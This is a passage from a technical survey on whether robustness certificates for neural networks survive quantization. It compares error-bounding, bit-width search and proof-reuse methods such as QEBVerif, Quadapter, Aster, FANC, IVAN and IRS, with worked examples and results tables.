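*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) propagates the difference itself through the layers. It uses the same identity as the recursion above but with intervals in place of absolute values, so positive and negative errors can partly cancel. The analysis also covers saturation. Over a given region, a full-precision ReLU neuron may be always on, always off, or on for some inputs and off for others. A quantized neuron has six such cases because it can also reach its upper limit, so the activation step has to handle 18 combinations.

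Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with weights and hidden values in Q2. The first hidden neuron's weights are rounded from 1.2 and −0.2 to 1.25 and −0.25. The neuron's error lies between −0.194 and 0.133, mostly because rounding the result can shift it by up to 0.125 in either direction. The second neuron's error lies between −0.204 and 0.123, but its full-precision value is never above 0.2 and its quantized value is never negative, so the method raises the lower end to −0.2. The output error then lies between −0.245 and 0.118. The simple recursion would give a wider range of ±0.326 for the same network.

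A second version of the analysis replaces the intervals with linear expressions in the network's inputs, which lets more errors cancel. If neither version proves the desired bound, QEBVerif encodes both networks as one mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver then either finds an input at which the error reaches the bound or proves that none exists.

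The next table shows the width of the error interval for digit classifiers, averaged over 30 images at a radius of three grey levels. It covers only the score of the predicted class and the analysis without integer programming.

| Hidden layers | Separate enclosures, 8 bits | Intervals, 8 bits | Linear expressions, 8 bits | Linear expressions, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 3.14 |
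| 2 of 100 | 24.58 | 5.99 | 2.14 | 7.11 |
| 3 of 100 | 55.42 | 40.84 | 3.48 | 14.90 |
| 2 of 512 | 32.43 | 8.99 | 2.39 | 11.11 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 226.1 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 50.30 |

Linear expressions do far better than separate enclosures here, but not on every network. On a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the 4-bit error interval at the smallest radius was 145.7 wide with linear expressions and 0.70 wide with separate enclosures. Zhang and colleagues explain that the large 4-bit rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer in the linear expressions.

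Integer programming helps a good deal on networks of moderate size. In a test that left out the largest digit classifier and the two largest ACAS Xu radii, QEBVerif proved 60% of the error bounds with linear expressions alone. With integer programming and a limit of one hour per task, it settled 86%. Giving the solver the error intervals of the hidden neurons as well raised this to 89%.

QEBVerif's standard query bounds only the error in the predicted class's score. This is not quite enough for the margin rule, because a rival's score could rise by more. A user could run the query for every class. A better option would be to subtract each rival's output weights from those of the correct class, in both networks, so that each output is the correct class's lead over one rival. The analysis would then bound the error in each lead, as the sharper version of the rule requires.

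### Equivalence up to δ

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, check the exact condition the margin rule requires. They call two networks locally δ-equivalent around x if every class score differs by less than δ at every real input in the ball. Their quantized network includes the step that rounds the input, so no separate correction for rounding is needed. Since the difference is strictly less than δ, a margin of exactly 2δ is enough.

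They also define global δ-equivalence, in which the ball contains every possible input. For images with 256 grey levels, that means a radius of 255. One such proof would give a δ for all of the network's certificates, but it would also have to cover images that are pure noise.

Their model follows PyTorch's 8-bit arithmetic, with arbitrary scales and zero points. They call the power-of-two scheme in QEBVerif a toy and warn that conclusions about it may not hold for networks from standard packages. The warning is fair, since a bound on f̂ is valid only for the arithmetic it models.

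The integer program is hard to solve because of its size. It contains both networks, mixes real and whole numbers, and has to consider every output, so Huang and colleagues divide it. They first split the claim that some score differs by δ or more into separate problems, then split these again by the range in which an output lies. Hundreds of processors work on the pieces, and several differently configured solvers run on each piece at the same time. This let them verify networks of moderate size that earlier methods could not handle.

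### Zonotopes

Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes for a faster approximate method. A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Suppose one neuron's value is 1 + 0.5e and another's is 2 + 0.5e. If we keep only their intervals, 0.5 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2.5, their difference could be anything from 0 to 2. A zonotope keeps the shared unknown e, which cancels when we subtract, so the difference is exactly 1.

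Zonotopes pass through a layer's multiplications and additions without loss. Rounding and saturation turn a neuron's response into a staircase with a flat part at each end. Debbas and colleagues enclose this staircase in a sloping strip, which they prove is always as narrow as possible. If the input range crosses a rounding threshold but stays within the format's limits, the strip has slope 1 and extends half a step above and below its center line. Treating rounding and saturation together adds one new unknown per neuron instead of two. A constrained version of the method also excludes values outside the format's range and solves a linear program for each end of each error interval.

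The experiment covered ten ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits around a single input point. The table gives the average width of the error interval over all outputs. The radius is in steps of 1/256.

| Radius | QEBVerif's linear expressions | Constrained zonotope | Plain zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
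| 13 | 74.0 | 111.9 | 175.0 |
| 19 | 194.4 | 326.5 | 512.2 |
| 26 | 435.0 | 705.6 | 1108.4 |

Constrained zonotopes give much tighter bounds than QEBVerif's linear expressions at the two smallest radii, but their intervals are 50% to 70% wider from radius 13 upwards. The advantage at small radii comes largely from the 6-bit networks. At radius 6, the constrained zonotopes' intervals were 5.1 wide and QEBVerif's 34.3 at 6 bits, compared with 3.7 and 2.8 at 10 bits. On average, a plain zonotope took 2 milliseconds, a constrained one 382 and QEBVerif's linear expressions 564. The comparison leaves out QEBVerif's integer programming, which is slower but tighter. The widths that Zhang and colleagues report for ACAS Xu are not comparable with these because they cover one network, five input points and only the predicted class.

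At radius 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the rounding step shrank by a factor of 16. This is because Debbas and colleagues send separate zonotopes through the two networks, with no unknowns in common, and subtract at the end. The width of the result is therefore the sum of the widths of the two networks' output ranges, which depends mainly on the size of the ball. They tried sharing the input's unknowns between the networks, but the average width stayed almost the same.

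This makes the bounds poorly suited to the margin rule. The method computes them by first enclosing the outputs of f̂ directly. Any δ obtained by subtracting separate enclosures must be at least as large as the gap between the highest possible score of f and the lowest possible score of f̂, so m − 2δ can never exceed the lead that the enclosure of f̂ guarantees by itself. A user can therefore check robustness from that enclosure without any certificate for f.

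### Small margins, deep networks and large balls

The margin rule is inconclusive for inputs whose margin is close to zero, and those are the inputs most likely to lose their guarantee. The quantized network may still be robust when the rule is inconclusive, as it was in the Q4 example.

Depth makes δ grow quickly. If N is 4 in every layer, each additional layer multiplies the earlier errors by 4, which takes two more fractional bits to offset. Even under the better analysis, the 4-bit error interval grows from 3.14 to 7.11 to 14.90 for the classifiers with one, two and three hidden layers of 100 neurons. A penalty on amplification like the one in defensive quantization could slow this growth, though it limits Euclidean distances rather than N. Wide input layers also increase δ. If an image's pixel values add up to 100 and the weights have a step of 1/128, the simple recursion gives an error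 bound of 0.39 from the first layer's weights alone.

A larger input ball makes the quantization error harder to absorb. The margin can shrink but not grow, because it is a minimum over more inputs, and the bound on δ rises because the values inside the network range more widely. In the ACAS Xu tests, the constrained zonotope's interval became about 500 times wider while the radius grew less than ninefold.

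Much of that growth may come from the methods rather than quantization. Zhang and colleagues used integer programming to narrow down the true error of their smallest digit classifier at radii of 3, 5 and 7 grey levels. At 8 bits the error hardly changed with the radius, but at 4 bits it rose significantly. They also found the 8-bit version robust on more of the 90 regions, and suggest that quantization error could guide the choice of format. The margin rule only partly supports this, because a small error preserves a certificate that has enough margin, but a large error does not show that an attack exists.

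## Can the number of bits be chosen so that the guarantee holds?

An engineer can start from the guarantee and search for the smallest format that keeps it, instead of fixing a format and then checking what it preserves. The search space is large because each layer can have its own bit-width, which is called mixed precision. With 51 possible widths per layer, a seven-layer network has about 900 billion combinations, and verifying a single one can take hours. Existing methods differ in how they narrow the search and in what they prove about the result.

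### Propose, check and repeat

Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, pair a search algorithm with a verifier. Their loop works as follows.

1. Store a few sample inputs.
2. Find the smallest total number of bits for which the original and quantized networks agree on the class of every stored input. A genetic algorithm does this by repeatedly varying and recombining lists of bit-widths.
3. Give both networks to ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, which looks for a disagreement anywhere in a region around one sample per class.
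4. If ESBMC finds a disagreement, store that input and go back to step 2. Otherwise, return the bit-widths.

Testing a candidate on a stored counterexample takes only one run of the network, so the search can quickly reject any later candidate that fails on it. The search allows 2 to 52 bits per layer and stops without a solution if even 52 bits in every layer fails.

A quantized network that agrees with the original throughout a region is robust there if the original is, but any attack that works on the original in that region also works on the quantized network. Matos and colleagues therefore assume that the original is already safe.

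| Network | Inputs that may vary | Bits per layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris, 3 hidden neurons | all 4 | 4, 3 | agreement proved |
| wheat seeds, 2 hidden neurons | all 7 | 4, 3 | agreement proved |
| wheat seeds, 15 hidden neurons | all 7 | 4, 2 | agreement proved |
| ACAS Xu, five networks | all 5 | between 5 and 14 | agreement proved |
| digits, smaller network | 5 or 10 of 784 | 4, 3 | agreement proved |
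| digits, smaller network | all 784 | 4, 3 | timeout |
| digits, larger network | 5 or 10 of 784 | 3, 3 | agreement proved |
| digits, larger network | all 784 | 3, 3 | timeout |

The method never completed a proof for a full ε-ball around an image, even though the larger digit network has only 35 neurons. The proofs in which 5 or 10 randomly chosen pixels vary do not cover an attacker who can change the other pixels.

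Every completed run finished in one iteration, so the first candidate that agreed on the samples also passed verification. The experiments therefore never tested the method's most distinctive part, using counterexamples to correct a bad choice of bits.

The guarantee applies only within the verified regions. Quantization lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 83.3% for the iris network and from 92.0% to 86.7% for the smaller digit network, so each quantized network must disagree with its original on some inputs outside those regions. The proofs also cover only the rounding of weights and biases. The original and quantized networks both compute in double precision, so the result does not carry over to an integer-only chip.

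*An automated method for neural network quantization refinement* (Matos Júnior, 2025) extends the method to CIFAR-10 and adds a second equivalence verifier. Matos Júnior reports that larger models remain difficult because verification is computationally demanding.

### Working back from the required output

*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Quadapter, a tool that first works out how much change each layer can tolerate. It starts with a property that the full-precision network satisfies, such as robustness at one input, and makes two passes.

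The backward pass starts from the outputs that satisfy the property. For each layer, it computes a set of values that the remaining full-precision layers always map to such outputs. Finding the exact set would take too much computation, so Quadapter starts with the region that the layer's values occupy in the original network and uses integer programming to widen it as far as possible while the outputs still satisfy the property.

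The forward pass rounds one layer at a time, starting with the first. For each layer, it tries widths from 1 to 16 fractional bits in increasing order and encloses the values that the layer can produce at each width. It keeps the first width for which the enclosure fits inside the safe set. If no width works, Quadapter returns "unknown".

The two-layer network from the Q4 and Q5 example illustrates this, with the same input and ε but only the weights and biases rounded. The network predicts class 1 if 1.1h₁ > 1.5h₂. Before the ReLU, the first hidden neuron's sum ranges from 0.55 to 0.85 within the ball and the second's from −0.0625 to 0.2125. Quadapter widens both neurons' regions by the same proportion, which here allows rounding to move the first sum by up to 0.116 and the second by up to 0.106. The first layer gets two fractional bits, because one would move the second sum by as much as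 0.36, while two move neither sum by more than 0.032. The output layer then needs only one fractional bit, and class 1 leads by at least 0.46.

One fractional bit would also have been enough for the first layer. Using one bit only lowers the second hidden value, which helps class 1, but the safe set limits changes in both directions. To reduce the number of unnecessary bits, a relaxed version of Quadapter allows the values of some neurons in each hidden layer, for example a quarter of them, to fall outside their safe sets. The result is still sound because the safe sets of earlier layers only guide the choice of bits, and the last check encloses the outputs of the fully quantized network and requires all of them to satisfy the property.

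Zhang and colleagues tested 250 robustness properties per network, using 50 images at radii of 1 to 5 grey levels. A standard verifier could prove all of them for the original network. These are the results for handwritten digits, with the average total bits per layer.

| Hidden layers | Properties kept, strict | Bits | Properties kept, relaxed | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 6, 3 | 250 | 4, 4 |
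| 2 | 248 | 8, 6, 3 | 249 | 5, 4, 4 |
| 3 | 175 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 208 | 8, 5, 4, 4 |
| 2, with more neurons | 228 | 8, 6, 3 | 227 | 4, 4, 4 |

Four networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, gave similar results. Over all eight networks, the strict version kept 90% of the properties and the relaxed one 94%. Depth causes most of the failures. Each backward step underestimates the safe set, so after several steps there is little room left for rounding in the first layer. With wider layers the main problem is time, and all the failures on the wide digit network were timeouts in the backward pass. The average run took about 19 seconds for the smallest digit network and 20 minutes for the wide one.

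Each search finds a format that preserves one property, so 250 searches may return 250 different formats, but a device needs one format for all its certificates. Taking the largest width found for each layer is not safe, because a certificate that holds at 6 bits can fail at 8. The search has to test each candidate format against all the properties.

Quadapter does this for a different guarantee, the absence of backdoors. A backdoor here is a small patch that reliably forces a chosen class when placed on an image. Quadapter found a shared format in 182 of 200 tasks with 3-by-3-pixel patches and 148 of 200 with 5-by-5 patches. The guarantee is statistical because it is based on a random sample of images.

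As with CEG4N, preserving a property at one input does not protect accuracy on other inputs. On the clothing network with three hidden layers, accuracy averaged 74.2% with the strict version's formats and 85.7% with the relaxed version's. Quadapter also leaves the intermediate values unrounded, so its proofs do not cover integer-only hardware.

### Choosing bits to meet an error limit

*Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents Aster, a tool for quantizing controllers, which output a quantity such as a steering command instead of a class. Safety proofs for such systems usually assume real arithmetic but can allow for a bounded output error. The user supplies that bound and the range of each input, and Aster looks for the fixed-point format that uses the fewest computing resources while keeping the error within the bound.

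Aster first computes the range of every intermediate value and reserves enough integer bits to prevent overflow. It then chooses the fractional bits by integer programming. Finally, it gives the weights and partial sums enough precision for each layer's result to be as accurate as assumed in the second step. Unlike CEG4N and Quadapter, it accounts for the rounding of intermediate values.

In the paper's small example, the output error must not exceed 0.1. Let a and b be the fractional bits kept after the first layer's multiplications and after its bias addition, and let c and d be the same for the second layer. The constraint is

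0.35 × (2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ) + 2⁻ᶜ + 2⁻ᵈ ≤ 0.1.

Each power of two is the largest error from one truncation. The factor 0.35 accounts for the effect of the weights on errors from the first layer. The second layer's weights would give 0.3, so the constraint is slightly stricter than necessary. Four bits everywhere give an error bound of 0.169, which is too high, and five give 0.084. A more efficient solution uses four bits after both sets of multiplications, then six and seven after the bias additions, for a bound of 0.098. It is more efficient because a layer has many more multiplications than bias additions.

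Lohar and colleagues tested Aster on 18 controllers with up to 44,545 parameters. It found a format for 15 of them with an error limit of 0.001 and for 14 with a limit of 0.00001. Three failed at both limits because the computed ranges of intermediate values grew to around a billion. Aster found a format for one of these, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, at the looser limit after the researchers narrowed one input's range from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129].

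For a car controller with 500 hidden neurons and a limit of 0.001, Aster assigned between 18 and 34 bits to each value. This is far more than the 2 to 14 bits per layer that CEG4N chose, partly because Aster has to bound the error for every input in the controller's operating range and also rounds the intermediate values. The search took under 50 seconds, compared with more than 2.7 hours for Daisy, an earlier general-purpose tool.

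### Choosing bits to keep a statistical certificate

None of these tools has handled a network the size of a modern image classifier. *ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reaches that size with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. The method derives a certified radius, measured in Euclidean distance, from how often the most common class appears. The certificate is statistical, with 99.9% confidence.

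ARQ instead lets the user set a limit on computation and searches for the largest average certified radius within it. A reinforcement-learning agent proposes bit-widths for the weights and intermediate values of every layer. ARQ quantizes the network, trains it briefly on noisy images and estimates the average radius on 500 validation images. The agent's reward is the difference between this average and the original network's.

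Yang and colleagues measure computation in bit operations, so multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16 and two 32-bit numbers takes 1,024. The table gives average certified radii for different noise levels σ. The CIFAR-10 network was limited to the equivalent of 3 bits throughout, or 0.84% of the original's operations. The ImageNet networks were limited to the equivalent of 4 bits, or 1.5%. The last column is for PACT, which uses the same bit-width in nearly all layers.

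| Network | σ | Full precision | ARQ | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.539 | 0.530 | 0.508 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.472 | 0.460 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.715 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.884 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.457 | 0.385 | 0.376 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.576 | 0.564 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.846 | 0.774 | 0.757 |

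ResNet-50 keeps almost all of its average radius, while MobileNetV2, a network designed to be small, loses between 9% and 16%. ARQ beats PACT in every row, though often only slightly. The search took 72 hours for ResNet-50 and under 3 hours for ResNet-20.

Yang and colleagues also report that some of their quantized networks outperform the original, which may be due to extra training. Fine-tuning the quantized ResNet-20 for 90 epochs instead of 10 raised its average radius from 0.530 to 0.545, above the original's 0.539. They do not report the original's average radius after the same extra training.

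Individual images can also lose their certificates while the average stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius above 0.25 fell from 56.0% to 54.6%, while the share above 1.0 rose from 21.8% to 22.2%. ARQ does not require any particular image to keep its radius, so anyone who relies on a specific certificate has to recompute it for the quantized network.

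### What one successful format implies about others

The four tools preserve different things.

| Tool | What it preserves | For which inputs | What it rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEG4N | the original network's class | regions around chosen samples | weights and biases |
| Quadapter | a property proved for the original | the region in that property | weights and biases |
| Aster | an output within a set error of the original's | the whole operating range | weights, biases and intermediate values |
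| ARQ | a large average radius, with statistical confidence | a sample of images | weights and intermediate values |

With CEG4N, Quadapter or ARQ, success in one format does not guarantee success in any other, even one with more bits. In the chain of three neurons with the threshold at 5/16, a search that starts from the fewest bits would stop at Q1, which is robust. An engineer who then added one bit as a safety margin would deploy Q2, which can be attacked.

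For the same reason, a search cannot safely skip formats. If it discards every smaller bit-width after a middle one fails, the format it returns will still have a valid proof, but one of the discarded smaller formats might also have passed. CEG4N avoids this because it rejects a candidate only if that candidate itself gets a stored input wrong. Quadapter tries every width in turn for each layer, though it does not go back to change earlier layers.

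Aster's error bound also holds for formats with more fractional bits and the same number of integer bits, because adding fractional bits shrinks every term in its constraint.

Lohar and colleagues leave classifiers to future work, but the margin rule suggests a way to apply such a bound to them. If the error limit is below half the smallest margin among a classifier's certificates, all those certificates survive in the chosen format and in every finer one. The certificate with the smallest margin then determines the number of bits for the whole network, so it may be more efficient to give up a few certificates with very small margins, or to verify those inputs separately on the quantized network.

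## Is it cheaper to reuse the old proof or to verify the quantized network afresh?

Each new format must be verified separately, so searching through several soon takes a long time. For their digit classifier at 8 bits, Giacobbe and colleagues needed a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes per image to decide exactly whether the fixed-point network was robust.

| Bits | Median time per image |
|---|---|
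| 6 | 18 min |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min |

At the median solving time for the 8-bit network, verifying 300 images takes about 1,100 hours of solver time, or about three days with the 14 solvers run in parallel in the experiments. That network is small, with only 106 neurons besides its 784 inputs. Even at 6 bits, the larger convolutional network took a median of 3 hours and 39 minutes per image.

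These times are from 2020, and exact verifiers have improved since then. QVIP handled an 8-bit digit classifier at three times the largest radius in the 2020 tests. However, exact verifiers still scale poorly.

Alsmann and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network against linear specifications, which include robustness, is NP-complete, as it is in exact arithmetic. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but no known method can find one or rule one out in a reasonable time for every network.

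Much of the proof for the full-precision network should also apply to the quantized one, because the two networks have the same layers and nearly the same weights. An engineer who has already verified the full-precision network might therefore avoid most of the work of verifying the quantized one.

### Reusing intermediate shapes

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents a tool called FANC that saves part of the first proof for reuse. FANC works with verifiers that enclose the possible values layer by layer, and it has three steps.

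1. Choose a middle layer of the original network and draw a box around the values that the input produces there. Enlarge the box for as long as the verifier can prove that the remaining layers map everything in it to the correct class. The result is called a template.
2. Adjust the template until the remaining layers of the quantized network also map everything in it to the correct class. This takes much less time than building a new one.
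3. Run the verifier on the quantized network, but only up to the chosen layer. If the enclosure fits inside the template, the property is proved. If it doesn't fit, continue through the remaining layers as usual.

In FANC's worked example, one neuron computes 5a + 5b, with a between 0 and 0.1 and b between 0.3 and 0.4, so its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If compression changes the first weight to 4, the value lies between 1.5 and 2.4, which any template that covers the original range also covers. If the weight becomes 6, the value can reach 2.6, and the proof carries over only if the template extends far enough beyond the original range to cover it. FANC therefore makes its templates as large as possible.

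One template can serve many queries about the same image. Verifying against an attacker who can place a small patch anywhere on the image takes a separate query for each position, and verifying against one who can change any few pixels takes a query for each set of pixels. The ordinary ε-ball gives only one query per image. Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on patch and few-pixel attacks, as well as on rotation and brightening. A later paper by the same group describes FANC as limited to patch, few-pixel and geometric attacks, so it does not directly replace a fresh proof for the certificates discussed so far.

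The tests used four architectures trained for robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, then quantized to 16-bit floating point, 16-bit integers and 8-bit integers. FANC proved the same number of properties as DeepZ, a zonotope-based verifier, and was up to 4.1 times as fast, with a median speedup of 1.55 times. The median speedup was 1.48 times on networks with 10% to 90% of their weights removed.

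FANC's second proof covers rounded weights in exact arithmetic, because the paper defines a network as a function on real numbers and quantization as a loss of precision in the weights. The proof does not cover integer execution, since an integer-only chip also rounds the intermediate values, and that rounding could push them out of the template.

### When templates save time

A simple calculation by Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, shows how much time templates can save. If every layer takes equally long to analyze, the speed-up is

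S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ · (L − k)/L).

L is the number of layers, k is the layer where the templates sit, and ρ is the share of queries that fit inside a template. The overhead c is the time spent making and searching templates, divided by the time for verifying all queries afresh.

For a network with seven layers, templates after the second layer and an overhead of 0.1, verification is 1.9 times as fast if 80% of the queries fit the templates. If only 10% fit, it is about 3% slower than without templates. Even if every query fits and the templates add no overhead, the speed-up can't exceed L/k, which is 3.5 here, because each query still has to pass through the first two layers. Placing the templates earlier raises this limit, but fewer queries may then fit.

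Das and colleagues studied reuse between queries on a single network, but the same calculation applies to a quantized network if c includes the time for adjusting the templates. They found that the share of queries that fit a template varies widely with the dataset, the type of attack and the training method, and that templates sometimes slow verification.

They attribute this to neurons whose input range crosses zero. The verifier can't determine whether such a neuron is on or off, so it uses a looser enclosure. If a neuron is undecided in any query a template covers, the template must leave it undecided too. When the undecided neurons differ between queries, a template large enough to cover all the queries is usually too loose to prove anything. Their tool, FastCert, tries a small sample of queries first and abandons templates that are unlikely to help. On attacks that change a few pixels,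 it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

### Reusing the tree of cases

Templates speed up incomplete verifiers. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool that speeds up complete verifiers and also handles ordinary ε-balls.

A ReLU network in real arithmetic is linear once we know which neurons are on. A complete verifier starts with a loose bound on the output. If this bound doesn't show whether the property holds, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, each of which allows a tighter bound. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The splits form a tree, and its leaves, the final cases, together cover the whole ball.

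IVAN saves this tree. It removes splits that barely improved the bounds, then starts verifying the quantized network from the leaves of the shortened tree. If a bound there is still too loose, IVAN splits that case further, preferring the neurons that helped most in the first proof. In the paper's example, a fresh proof computes nine bounds, reusing the full tree requires five, and reusing the shortened tree requires three.

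IVAN computes a new bound for the quantized network at every leaf rather than reusing the old bounds. It uses the old tree only as a guide for dividing the problem, so a poor tree can waste time but can't produce a false certificate.

These speed-ups are relative to a fresh proof with the same verifier. All the networks are image classifiers except ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which the verifier splits the input range instead of the neurons.

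| Network | Neurons | 16-bit integers | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 |
| digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 |

Most of the time saved comes from a few hard properties. In the best case, on the fully connected digit network at 16 bits, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy properties took slightly longer to verify because IVAN has to store and process the tree, but they take little time anyway. IVAN also proved up to four properties per network that the fresh verifier did not finish in time, and it never timed out on one that the fresh verifier solved.

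The speed-up is smaller at 8 bits than at 16 for every network. When Ugare and colleagues changed all the weights at random instead of rounding them, IVAN was 1.29 to 1.97 times as fast as a fresh proof for changes of 2%. For changes of 10%, it was slower than a fresh proof on four of the five image classifiers, and on one it took almost twice as long. The old tree helps most when the two networks are nearly the same, which is also when the old verdict is most likely to still hold. Ugare and colleagues did not test formats below 8 bits, where verdicts change most often, but the trend suggests that reuse would save less time there.

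They also prove when an old tree needs no further splits, for changes to the last layer's weights only. The condition is

‖change in the weights‖ ≤ |b| / (‖c‖ · η).

Here b is the lowest bound that the tree gives for the original network, c is the vector that defines the property (for robustness, the correct class's score minus a rival's), and η is the maximum length of the last layer's input vector. If the property holds for the original network, b is a proved margin, and the condition keeps the lead from changing by more than b. The condition is therefore a version of the margin rule for rounding in a single layer.

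### Reuse or simpler arithmetic?

IVAN's second proof, like FANC's, applies to a network with rounded weights that computes in real numbers. The paper treats quantization as a small change to the weights, and its splitting method needs each case to be linear. Rounding the intermediate values would break that linearity.

Leaving out this rounding seems to save far more time than reusing the old proof. For the five properties of the fully connected digit network that IVAN helped most at 8 bits, fresh proofs took 130.6 seconds in total, or about 26 seconds each. Reusing the old tree cut the total to 40.3 seconds, a factor of about 3. The exact fixed-point proofs of Giacobbe and colleagues took hours, even though their network had 96 hidden neurons instead of 512 and the changes to the image were smaller. That is hundreds of times longer than a fresh proof without the rounding, though the comparison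 is rough because the machines and verifiers differ.

With weight-only quantization, a fresh real-valued proof may therefore already be fast enough to compute. For an integer-only device, neither tool proves anything about the network that runs on the device. An engineer could either combine a real-valued proof with a bound on the remaining error, as in the margin rule, or verify the fixed-point network exactly.

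### Randomized smoothing

Another kind of certificate does not depend on a mathematical model of the arithmetic at all. Randomized smoothing, the method behind ARQ's certificates, turns a classifier f into a new one, g, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. If one class wins on most noisy copies of x, then a slightly different input has almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so the same class should win there too. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made this precise in 2019. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and f returns class A on a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then g returns A for every input within Euclidean distance

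R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower bound on it from thousands of samples. A certificate with 99.9% confidence comes from a procedure that overestimates p at most once in a thousand times. If the estimate is correct, the certificate covers every input within the radius.

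The proof depends only on the outputs of the network f, so f can use any arithmetic. Rounding the inputs is also fine if the noise is added first, because the rounding is then part of f. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not f, so the device has to run f on many noisy copies of the input for each answer, which uses up some of the time that quantization saves.

### Adjusting a smoothing certificate

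Quantization changes some of the network's answers on noisy copies, so it changes p. Estimating p again requires running the quantized network on thousands of noisy copies of every test image. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) presents IRS, a method that reduces this work by estimating how often the original and quantized networks disagree.

Let ζ be an upper bound on the probability that f and its quantized version f̂ return different classes on a noisy copy of x. When f̂ fails to return A, either f also fails or the two networks disagree. So f̂ returns A with probability at least p − ζ, and the certified radius of its smoothed version is at least

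R̂ = σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ),

provided that p − ζ is above 1/2.

To estimate ζ, IRS stores the random seeds and the answers from the first certification. It then runs f̂ on some of the same noisy copies, counts the disagreements and computes an upper confidence bound. For 8-bit quantization with 1,000 samples per image, ζ averaged 0.009 for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 for a 50-layer one on ImageNet. Part of this is sampling uncertainty, since even with no disagreements in 1,000 samples, the upper bound is about 0.005 at 99% confidence.

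The method saves time because disagreements are rare, and the probability of a rare event takes fewer samples to estimate. Estimating a probability to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if the true value is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%. Since p can lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1, estimating it directly can take many more samples.

The radius shrinks more when p is closer to 1. With σ = 1 and ζ = 0.009, it falls from 1.28 for the original network to 1.23 for the quantized one when p is 0.9, and from 3.09 to 2.33 when p is 0.999. Estimating p afresh also takes little computation when p is very close to 1, so IRS switches to an ordinary fresh estimate above a threshold, which Ugare and colleagues set at 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet.

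In the main experiment, they certified 500 images at full precision with 100,000 samples each, then certified the 8-bit network with 5% to 50% as many samples. For the CIFAR-10 network, IRS reached the same average radius as a fresh certification in 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, or 4.1 times as fast. For the ImageNet network, it took 40.6 hours instead of 53.9, or 1.33 times as fast. A larger test with fewer samples covered other formats and noise levels. These are some of its average speed-ups.

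| Network | σ | float16 | bfloat16 | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 2.85 | 2.41 | 2.65 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 3.02 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.43 |

IRS saves most when p is small, and more noise makes p smaller. It stops being useful once the budget for the quantized network exceeds about 70% of the original number of samples. A fresh estimate of p then gives a larger radius because it doesn't subtract ζ. Either of the two estimates in IRS can be wrong, so their error rates add up. Two estimates at 99.9% confidence give a certificate at 99.8%, and the comparison used the same level for the fresh certification.

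Unlike FANC and IVAN, IRS certifies the network as it ran. The 8-bit networks ran in PyTorch on an ordinary processor, so the samples include PyTorch's rounding on that processor. Certifying a network on a chip that rounds differently requires new samples, either from that chip or from a simulator that reproduces its arithmetic exactly.

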